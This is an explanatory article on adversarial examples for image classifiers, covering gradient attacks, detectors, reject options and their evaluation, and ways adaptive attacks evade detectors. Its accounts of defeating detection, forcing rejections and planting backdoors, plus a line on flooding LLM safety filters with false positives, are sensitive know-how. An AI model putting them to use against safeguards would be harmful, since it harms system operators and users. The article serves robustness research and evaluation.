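# Detecting adversarial examples: how detectors and rejection work, and why they are not yet reliable

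## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual case is a photograph that looks like the original to a person but gets a different label from the model, often with high confidence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as evasion, an attack on a trained model in use. Its examples include stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. A detector scores each incoming input and flags it as adversarial when the score crosses a threshold. The system can then decline to answer and hand the flagged input to a fallback or a person.

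Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define adversarial examples using C(x), the label that a classifier gives to an input x. For an ordinary input x with label l, x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ l. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t beforehand and needs C(x′) = t.

### How close is close

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for grey images and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for colour ones, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference. The perturbation budget, ε, is the greatest distance the attacker may move the image from the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*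 (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an ℓ∞ budget as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change.

The most common budget is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

Three collections of labelled images come up again and again:

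- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, 32 × 32 pixels each.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, fixed the budgets at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an ℓ2 attacker can use the whole 0.5 on a single number and move it halfway across its range, which the ℓ∞ budget would not allow. A claim about a detector is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the distance and ε. Neither distance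 matches human perception exactly, but the working assumption is that the true label stays the same within the budget.

### Logits and latent space

Each layer of a neural network classifier turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The intermediate lists are the network's activations, and the space they lie in is its latent space, or feature space.

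In an invented example, a network has three classes and only two activations, h₁ and h₂, in its last inner layer. It computes the logit for cat as 2h₁, for dog as h₁ + h₂ and for truck as h₂ − h₁. A photograph of a cat produces the activations (2, 1). The logits are 4, 3 and −1, which softmax turns into 73% cat, 27% dog and under 1% truck. An attacker then changes the pixels slightly, which moves the activations to (1.2, 1.6). The logits become 2.4, 2.8 and 0.4, and the network classifies the photograph as a dog with 57% probability.

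Suppose ordinary dog photographs gather around (1, 4). The attacked photograph has the label "dog" but lies 2.4 units from the dogs and only 1 unit from its starting point among the cats. Many detectors look for this kind of mismatch. Real latent spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the pattern is far less clear there. Still, *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors from one network to another, reports that intermediate activations hold useful signals beyond the network's final confidence.

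### How attacks follow gradients

Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. The training procedure adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to them. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this type, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

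x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss on input x with true label y, and "sign" keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. They explain that such small changes suffice because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a change that follows the signs of the weights shifts the output by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is nearly 5, more than enough to change the classification in the invented cat example above. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by about 0.1.

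The method also worked on real networks. At ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, it raised a convolutional network's error to 87%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The most obvious detector, which flags answers with low confidence, would therefore miss many of these errors.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel by a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared PGD with the one-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, using a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images,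 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a method using only gradients will rarely find a much higher loss than PGD does.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. In its ℓ2 form it uses gradient descent to minimise

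‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second is a misclassification loss, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t, with a floor of −κ. For the invented cat with "dog" as the target, this loss starts at 4 − 3 = 1 and goes below zero once "dog" has the highest logit. Changing the image further doesn't reduce the loss once it reaches the floor, so κ = 0 produces an image that is only just classified as a dog, and a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The constant c weights the loss against the distance. If c is too small, the image barely moves and keeps its label, and if c is too large, the image moves further than it needs to, so the attack searches for a good value by repeatedly halving an interval. The loss uses logits because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, and no single c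 would then work well.

All these attacks can fail for technical reasons, and a failed attack makes a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020) showed one such case in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network gives the right class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again.

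Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and use different losses, a third (FAB) looks for minimal changes, and the fourth (Square Attack) uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. On RobustBench, each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change (the definition needs an extra clause for classifiers that can reject inputs). An attack can only put an upper bound on it, because a better attack might lower it further. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

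### Why researchers turned to detection

The direct defence against an adversarial example is to classify it correctly. The most widely studied way to do this is adversarial training, which attacks the training inputs with PGD as the model learns and trains the model to label them correctly, minimising the loss under the worst change PGD can find. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, by July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The average robust accuracy over 98 models was 53.44%.

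Even in the best case, the models therefore still misclassify about one image in four. Bunzel also found that on clean images, the CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

The situation was much worse in 2017. A defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke it with the attack described above and two related attacks, all of which succeeded on every image. Most other defences of the period had also failed to classify attacked inputs correctly, so researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner counted ten detection schemes in seven papers published within about a year. Detection is appealing because a detector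 does not have to work out what the picture shows, and a separate detector leaves an accurate classifier unchanged.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A detector gives higher scores to inputs that look more suspicious and flags those that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three ordinary ones score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three adversarial images and no ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes it flag all three adversarial images, but also one of the three ordinary ones.

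The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies across its full range. AUC, the area under that curve, equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. In the example, the attacked image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

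Designers usually set the threshold using ordinary data, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, uses a target false-positive rate of 2%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, aim for 5%. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, a verifier, to check its answers. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's chosen class. They set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of the scores on ordinary images. In testing on CIFAR-10, this method wrongly flagged 5.55% of ordinary images.

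Their results also show how AUC can overstate a detector's usefulness. Against PGD aimed at both networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the verifier reached an AUC of 79% but caught only 39% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 22% at 1%. AUC counts every threshold, including those nobody would use because the detector would reject a third or half of all ordinary inputs. The true-positive rate at a low, stated false-positive rate is more useful.

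An AUC can also fall far below 50%. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked four older kinds of detector on the same images, the AUCs were between 0.6% and 3%, meaning that the detectors usually scored attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones. Reversing the rule to flag images that look too normal would help little, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could optimise against that rule too.

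### What the attacker knows

Those AUCs come from attackers with full knowledge of the detector. The same detector can look excellent against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, so Carlini and Wagner test each detector against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

At the lowest level, the attacker knows the classifier but not that a detector exists. A detector that fails here is of little use, since the attacker has made no effort to evade it. At the middle level, the attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no copy of it or of the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. The resulting adversarial examples often work on the real system too, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models trained for the same task. At the highest level, usually called a white-box attack, the attacker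 has full access, including the detector's parameters, and can compute gradients through the whole system. NIST separately lists query access, which lets an attacker submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidences, as a customer of an online service could.

The 2016 Carlini-Wagner paper calls the assumption that an attacker has full access "conservative and realistic", because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that. A defence that holds against an attacker with full access should also hold against one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

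An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so against a detector it tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. AutoAttack is strong, but it is not adaptive in this sense when run on the classifier alone. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at a perturbation size of 8/255. AutoAttack's objective does not penalise images for being detectable, so a high detection rate against it is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

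Even an adaptive evaluation can be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including detectors. The designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive evaluations, but better-designed attacks broke all thirteen. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to study the particular defence and write a loss whose optimum defeats it.

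## The reject option and what it costs

A system that declines to label an input still has to deal with it, whether by running another model, using a default or asking a person. Each of these has drawbacks, so the system should reject an input only when answering would be worse.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so the system should reject when

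p < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) traces the idea of letting a classifier abstain to the 1970s. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) states the rule for a rejection cost c between 0 and 0.5. With two classes, the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a rejection that cost more than 0.5 would never be worthwhile.

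For the invented cat classifier from the previous section, a rejection penalty of 0.3 gives a threshold of 0.7. The clean photograph got 73% for cat, so the average penalty for answering is 0.27 and the system answers. The attacked photograph got 57% for dog, so the average penalty for answering is 0.43 and the system rejects it. If the rejection penalty were only 0.2, the threshold would be 0.8 and the system would reject the clean photograph too.

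### Coverage and selective risk

It is often hard to assign a numerical penalty to a rejection. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification" in 2010 for a classifier paired with a separate function that decides which inputs to reject. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. The designer can instead fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix an acceptable risk and answer as many inputs as possible.

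The traditional rejection score is the largest softmax probability, or confidence (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). It works well on ordinary data. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Accuracy on clean images was 95.36% without rejection and 98.40% on the accepted images.

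### Why confidence fails under attack

Chow's rule assumes that p is the real probability that the label is correct. The softmax output is only an estimate, and an attacker can raise it. In the cat example, the attack stopped soon after "dog" became the top label. If the attacker keeps going until the activations reach (2, 5), the logits for cat, dog and truck become 4, 7 and 3, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 94%. Under the rule, the expected loss from answering is then 0.06, so the system accepts a wrong label.

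The same thing happened to the CIFAR-10 classifier that Pang and colleagues tested. Under ten steps of PGD, its accuracy was 0.22% without rejection and 0.18% with it. The attack was designed only to cause wrong answers, but it also raised the classifier's confidence in them enough to avoid rejection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far deliberately attacked the confidence score on CIFAR-10, 99.4% of the successful attacks got past the threshold.

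Adversarial training helps a little. In the same ten-step test, an adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 53.58% on all attacked images and 57.23% on those it accepted. But a more robust network does not necessarily have a better rejection score. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training under identical conditions. It scored rejection by AUGRC, roughly the share of all inputs that a model both gets wrong and accepts, averaged over coverage levels (lower is better). One newer method raised accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, from 68.05% to 69.90%, but its AUGRC got slightly worse, from 7.85 to 8.00. The coverage figures are more worrying. For three strong methods, an operator who accepts a selective risk of 5% could let the model answer only 18–26% of images under AutoAttack, even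 though AutoAttack does not try to evade rejection.

The usual reasons for rejecting an input also don't suit adversarial examples well. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which mistakes are likely, from novelty rejection, for inputs very unlike the training data. A classifier labels a strong adversarial example with high confidence, so the example doesn't register as ambiguous. Its pixels are almost those of an ordinary photograph, so it may not register as novel either.

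### Robust accuracy with detection

A classifier that can reject needs a different measure of success, since a rejection is neither a correct label nor a wrong one. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a formal definition. Write ⊥ for a rejection and d for the chosen distance. A system f succeeds on an input x with true label y if

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

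Robust accuracy with detection is the share of inputs on which the system succeeds, and robust error with detection is the share on which it fails. To succeed on an input, the system must label the original correctly, though it may reject altered versions. If a system rejects everything, its robust accuracy is zero because it never labels an original correctly.

Many detector papers don't report this number, but a reader can often bound it. The system can fail on an input in only three ways: the classifier mislabels the original, the detector flags the original, or some altered version gets through with a wrong label. So

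robust error ≤ false-positive rate + missed attacks + ordinary error

Tramèr applied this to Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 CIFAR-10 detector. The classifier's ordinary error was 5%, and the detector reportedly missed at most 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 20%. The claimed robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%. This bound is pessimistic because it counts an input twice if the system fails on it in two ways, but it holds only if the attacks used to measure the 19% miss rate were strong enough. Tramèr considered 56% far too high to believe at that perturbation budget, given his proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification.

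The same sum lets us compare newer detectors. For the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained, ordinary error was 7.0%, the false-positive rate was 5.6%, and 57.2% of the successful attacks went undetected. Subtracting these from 100% gives an accuracy under attack of at least 30%. It can't be much more than 40%, because the attack beat the whole system on more than half of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Pang and colleagues reported that by 2021 the best adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench already reached about 67% on CIFAR-10 without rejecting anything. The comparison favours the verifier, since each attack on it had to produce one preassigned wrong label, while a real attacker could usually settle for any of nine.

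### A million inputs

These rates don't measure how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

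Security researchers know this as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives on live data from many clients than its developers expected. They traced the excess to the base rate.

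AUC hides the problem, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It doesn't even pin down what happens at a low false-positive rate. Imagine two detectors:

- Detector A gives 80% of attacks a higher score than any ordinary input, and gives the other 20% a lower score than any ordinary input.
- Detector B gives every attack a score that is higher than 80% of ordinary inputs and lower than the other 20%.

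Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 80%. On the million inputs, A can catch 80 attacks with no false alarms, while B catches none until it has raised about 200,000 false alarms. Tramèr excluded detectors from his survey if their papers reported only an AUC, because he could not derive a useful bound from it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the true-positive rate), computing AUC only over false-positive rates that an operator could tolerate, and stating the workload that false alarms create.

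The 90% detection rate in the example is also optimistic, because it holds only if attackers send every image their attack produces. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test each image first and send only those that pass. The operator would then still have 50,000 false alarms but would catch hardly any adversarial images.

### What can follow a rejection

The system can pass rejected inputs to a slower, more careful model. If that model costs ten times as much to run as the main one, a false-positive rate of 5% raises the computing bill by about half. The slower model also has to withstand the attack. If it resembles the main model, it adds little protection, because attacks on one tend to work on the other and an attacker with full access can optimise against both at once.

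Rejecting an input causes little disruption when the system has a safe default it can use immediately, as when a mail server quarantines a suspicious message. A safe default is harder to find in driving. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign and may then have no safe way to react until a person steps in and adjusts the speed.

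Human reviewers have an advantage over models because the altered image still looks right to them. Someone who sees a cat will label it a cat, so the attack only causes a delay. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) suggests that the classifier handle easy cases in medical diagnosis and a person handle the difficult ones. But because the altered image looks normal, the reviewer usually can't tell that anyone has tampered with it. A mismatch between the reviewer's label and the one the classifier would have given is a better clue.

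Human review works when there are few rejections and the decision isn't urgent. In the example above, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each alarm needs about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour days, to find 90 attacks. One person can do this if the million inputs arrive over a year, but if they arrive in a day, it takes more than 50 people. Adding reviewers would not help a car travelling at 100 km/h, because it covers 28 metres every second and can't wait for even one review.

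### Attacks that force rejections

Some attackers try to make the system reject inputs. They can search for a small change that lowers the classifier's confidence, which is often easier than finding one that produces a confident wrong label. If a person reviews the rejected inputs, an attacker can submit so many that the reviewer misses the real attacks or the service stops. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes the same tactic against language models, where an attacker triggers false positives in a safety filter so that it blocks legitimate requests.

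An attacker can also alter only the confidence and leave every label unchanged, so a user who checks only the labels would not notice. Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to study such attacks, according to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). Their attacks make a system more likely to reject its correct answers and to accept its wrong ones.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked systems that answer only when a certifier can prove that no change within the budget would alter the label. A sound certifier cannot issue a false proof, so they made the proofs fail instead. They planted a backdoor during training so that adding a trigger pattern to an input made the system abstain. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage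 points, and the existing backdoor defences they adapted had little or no effect. The attack requires influence over the training data or the model's supplier. They argue that when time or money is limited, constant use of the fallback will reduce either the system's accuracy or its availability.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems in which a trained router sends each query to a model or to one of several experts. An attacker can also use small changes to the input to send the query to a worse expert or to a particular one. In their example, a specialist who is paid per query has an accomplice steer extra cases to them. They propose training the router against the most harmful input change within a set size limit.

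Robust accuracy with detection does not account for any of this, because it counts every rejected adversarial input as a success, no matter how small the change or how burdensome the fallback.

### Classifiers trained to reject

Where ordinary adversarial training aims for high confidence in the correct label, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, wanted low confidence on attacked images, so that a threshold could catch them. During training, their method (CCAT) looks for the change δ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. It then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ. Within the budget,

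λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. They used ρ = 10, which makes λ fall steeply. With ten classes, the target confidence in the correct label is 100% for a clean image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and barely above 10% at half of it. The hope was that confidence would stay low beyond the budget and for kinds of attack that the network had never met.

"Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training" (CCAT) sets the threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images and does not report AUC, because rejecting a significant fraction of those images would be unacceptable. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, CCAT's error on accepted inputs was 39.1% under the attack used in training, compared with 56.0% for comparable adversarial training with the same reject option. Under ℓ2 attacks, which neither network had seen in training, CCAT's error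 was 29.0% and adversarial training's was 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, CCAT did somewhat worse than adversarial training under the attack used in training (68.4% compared with 62.7%) but much better under ℓ2 attacks (52.2% compared with 98.4%).

In their SVHN results, the strongest single run of any attack produced an error of only 23.6%, but the worst case over 84 runs was 39.1%. When attacks succeed this unevenly, the results call for caution because a better attack may well exist. Chen and colleagues later built stronger attacks. Against these, CCAT's robust error with detection on CIFAR-10 was 72.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. CCAT still did much better on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, beyond the 0.3 used in training. Its error was 24.5%, while ordinary adversarial training failed on every image.

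Pang and colleagues argue for rejecting likely mistakes rather than everything adversarial, because an adversarially trained network still labels more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ideal score would be the probability that the network gives to the true label, which they call true confidence. Among inputs whose ordinary confidence, the probability of the predicted label, is above 1/2, true confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the predicted label is correct, the two scores are equal, so true confidence is also above 1/2. If it is wrong, true confidence is below 1/2, because all the other labels together have less than half of the probability.

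The true label is unknown when the system is in use, so Pang and colleagues trained an extra branch of the network to output a correction factor A between 0 and 1, such that confidence × A approximates true confidence. They proved that the separation still holds if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ) (67% for ξ = 0.5). But ξ is unknown for any given input, and an attacker will look for inputs on which A is badly wrong.

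Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy on accepted images rose only slightly, from 57.30% with plain confidence to 58.21%. In the ten-step test, true confidence would have given 88.75%, so the learned substitute achieved very little of the possible gain. Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the rejection score together, and their method still did better than the alternatives they tried. But under the attacks by Chen and colleagues, Pang and colleagues' method had a robust error with detection of 51.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the plain confidence threshold.

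Chen and colleagues were mainly concerned with the harm that rejections cause. With a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, CCAT had a respectable robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. Yet for 99.3% of test images, they found a change of 0.02 or less that made it reject. This happens because CCAT's target confidence falls steeply as the change grows. With a training budget of 0.3, the target is already down to about 55% at a change of 0.02. A person could still easily read the digit after such a small change, but an attacker could use it to make the system reject nearly any image.

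They therefore proposed stratified rejection, which penalizes rejecting a slightly altered input more than rejecting a heavily altered one. With a step loss, the penalty is 1 for changes up to some fraction of the attacker's budget ε and 0 for larger ones. With a ramp loss, the penalty for rejecting a change of size r is (1 − r/ε)^t. If ε = 8/255 and t = 2, the penalty is 0.56 for a change of 2/255 and 0.06 for a change of 6/255. The attacker picks the change that causes the largest loss, either through a wrong label, which has a loss of 1, or through a penalized rejection. The total robust loss is the average of these largest losses over all inputs.

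Their defence, CPR, runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if the label flips. In effect, it rejects everything in a band around the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose each clean image lies at least 6/255 from the boundary and the attacker can change it by up to 8/255. The attacker can then get at most 2/255 past the boundary, so rejecting everything within 2/255 of the boundary stops every wrong label. Changes of less than 4/255 never reach this band, so the system still classifies those images correctly.

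Real images are often closer to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a radius of about 1.4/255, which rejected roughly 5% of correctly classified clean images. With a step loss covering the first 5% of the budget, standard adversarial training with CPR had a total robust loss of 0.433, against 0.501 for the same training with a confidence threshold. CCAT scored 1.000, the worst possible. Chen and colleagues designed attacks specifically against CPR, some to force rejections after tiny changes and others to find wrong labels that stay stable, which makes the gain more believable than most. CPR needs ten extra gradient steps for every input, and the system still fails on more than 40% of images.

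More recent work has tried to build the uncertainty into the network's output. Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, in which the network assigns each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 1 and 0 gives 75%, 17% and 8%, while no evidence for any class gives a third each. The system rejects an input when the probabilities are too evenly spread. During training, an attack searches for the change to the input that most distorts the evidence, and the network learns to keep the distortion small.

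Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the earlier method with the best balance of the two. Older methods often failed to improve both measures. But the evaluation used only PGD and AutoAttack, neither of which targeted the rejection score. CCAT also looked strong until it was tested with stronger attacks on its rejection score.

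## Detectors that measure distance and density in feature space

An attacker can raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong label, so several groups looked for signs of an attack in the activations deeper inside the network. They reasoned that because an attack changes the label without changing what the picture shows, the activations should cross the classifier's boundary without reaching the region where ordinary images of the new class lie. In the invented example from the first section, the network classifies a cat photograph as a dog, but the photograph's activations are (1.2, 1.6), while those of ordinary dogs cluster around (1, 4).

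In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, the thin surface that natural images occupy within the space of all possible pixel patterns. They recognized that distance may reveal little about an adversarial example that lands very near the part of the manifold belonging to the class the model wrongly assigns it. Attackers later learned to produce such examples.

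### Kernel density

The detector that Feinman and colleagues built stores φ(s), the last hidden layer's activations, for every training image s. When the network gives a new input x the label t, the detector compares φ(x) with the stored activations of Xₜ, the training images of class t:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in Xₜ

A training image adds 1 to the sum if its activations are identical to those of x, and almost nothing if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets how fast the contribution fades with distance. A low K(x) means that the input has few neighbours in its supposed class, so the detector flags it. Without the minus sign, the score would grow with distance. Carlini and Wagner omit it, which must be a slip, because they too treat a low score as suspicious.

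Suppose σ = 1 and, for simplicity, all the training dogs sit at (1, 4). An ordinary dog photograph half a unit away has a density of exp(−0.25) = 0.78. The attacked cat is at a squared distance of 5.8, so its density is exp(−5.8) = 0.003.

Feinman and colleagues combined density with a measure of how much the network's predictions varied over 50 runs, each with randomly chosen units switched off. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The harmless images included copies with random noise about as large as the attacks' changes, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting altered pixels.

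Carlini and Wagner then tested density on its own with their ℓ2 attack, at first without trying to evade the detector. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they found the closest adversarial example they could and compared its density with the original's. The adversarial example had the higher density in 80% of cases, so a detector that flags low densities cannot work on those images.

Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on CIFAR-10, where density fell for 92.4% of their Carlini-Wagner examples. But they used a version of the attack that limits how many pixels change, and its changes had an average ℓ2 size of 2.70. In another of Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 tests, the ℓ2 attack fooled an undefended network with changes averaging only 0.169. The networks also differed. Feinman and colleagues' network was 82.6% accurate on clean images, and Carlini and Wagner's was 91.5% accurate.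 Whichever difference mattered more, low density depended on the attack and the network, and an attacker can choose the attack.

The detector did better on MNIST, where it caught the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a term to the attack's loss:

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

Here m is the median of −log K over the training images, so the term reaches zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector will usually flag, and then uses gradient descent on the extended loss to move it to a denser region. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from only 100 randomly chosen training images.

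The attack succeeded on MNIST, but the detector raised the mean ℓ2 distortion required from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much. When Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker only the other 5%, the attack worked just as well with the same distortion.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

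In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that density doesn't capture how an input's neighbours are arranged. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours. But the normal point's neighbours spread out as they would in a space of about 1.5 dimensions, compared with about 4.4 for the adversarial point's.

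The number of dimensions shows in how fast neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 2² = 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³ = 8. If the number of data points around an input grows eightfold when the radius doubles, the data there are roughly three-dimensional. Ma and colleagues estimate this local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

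LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/r_k)]

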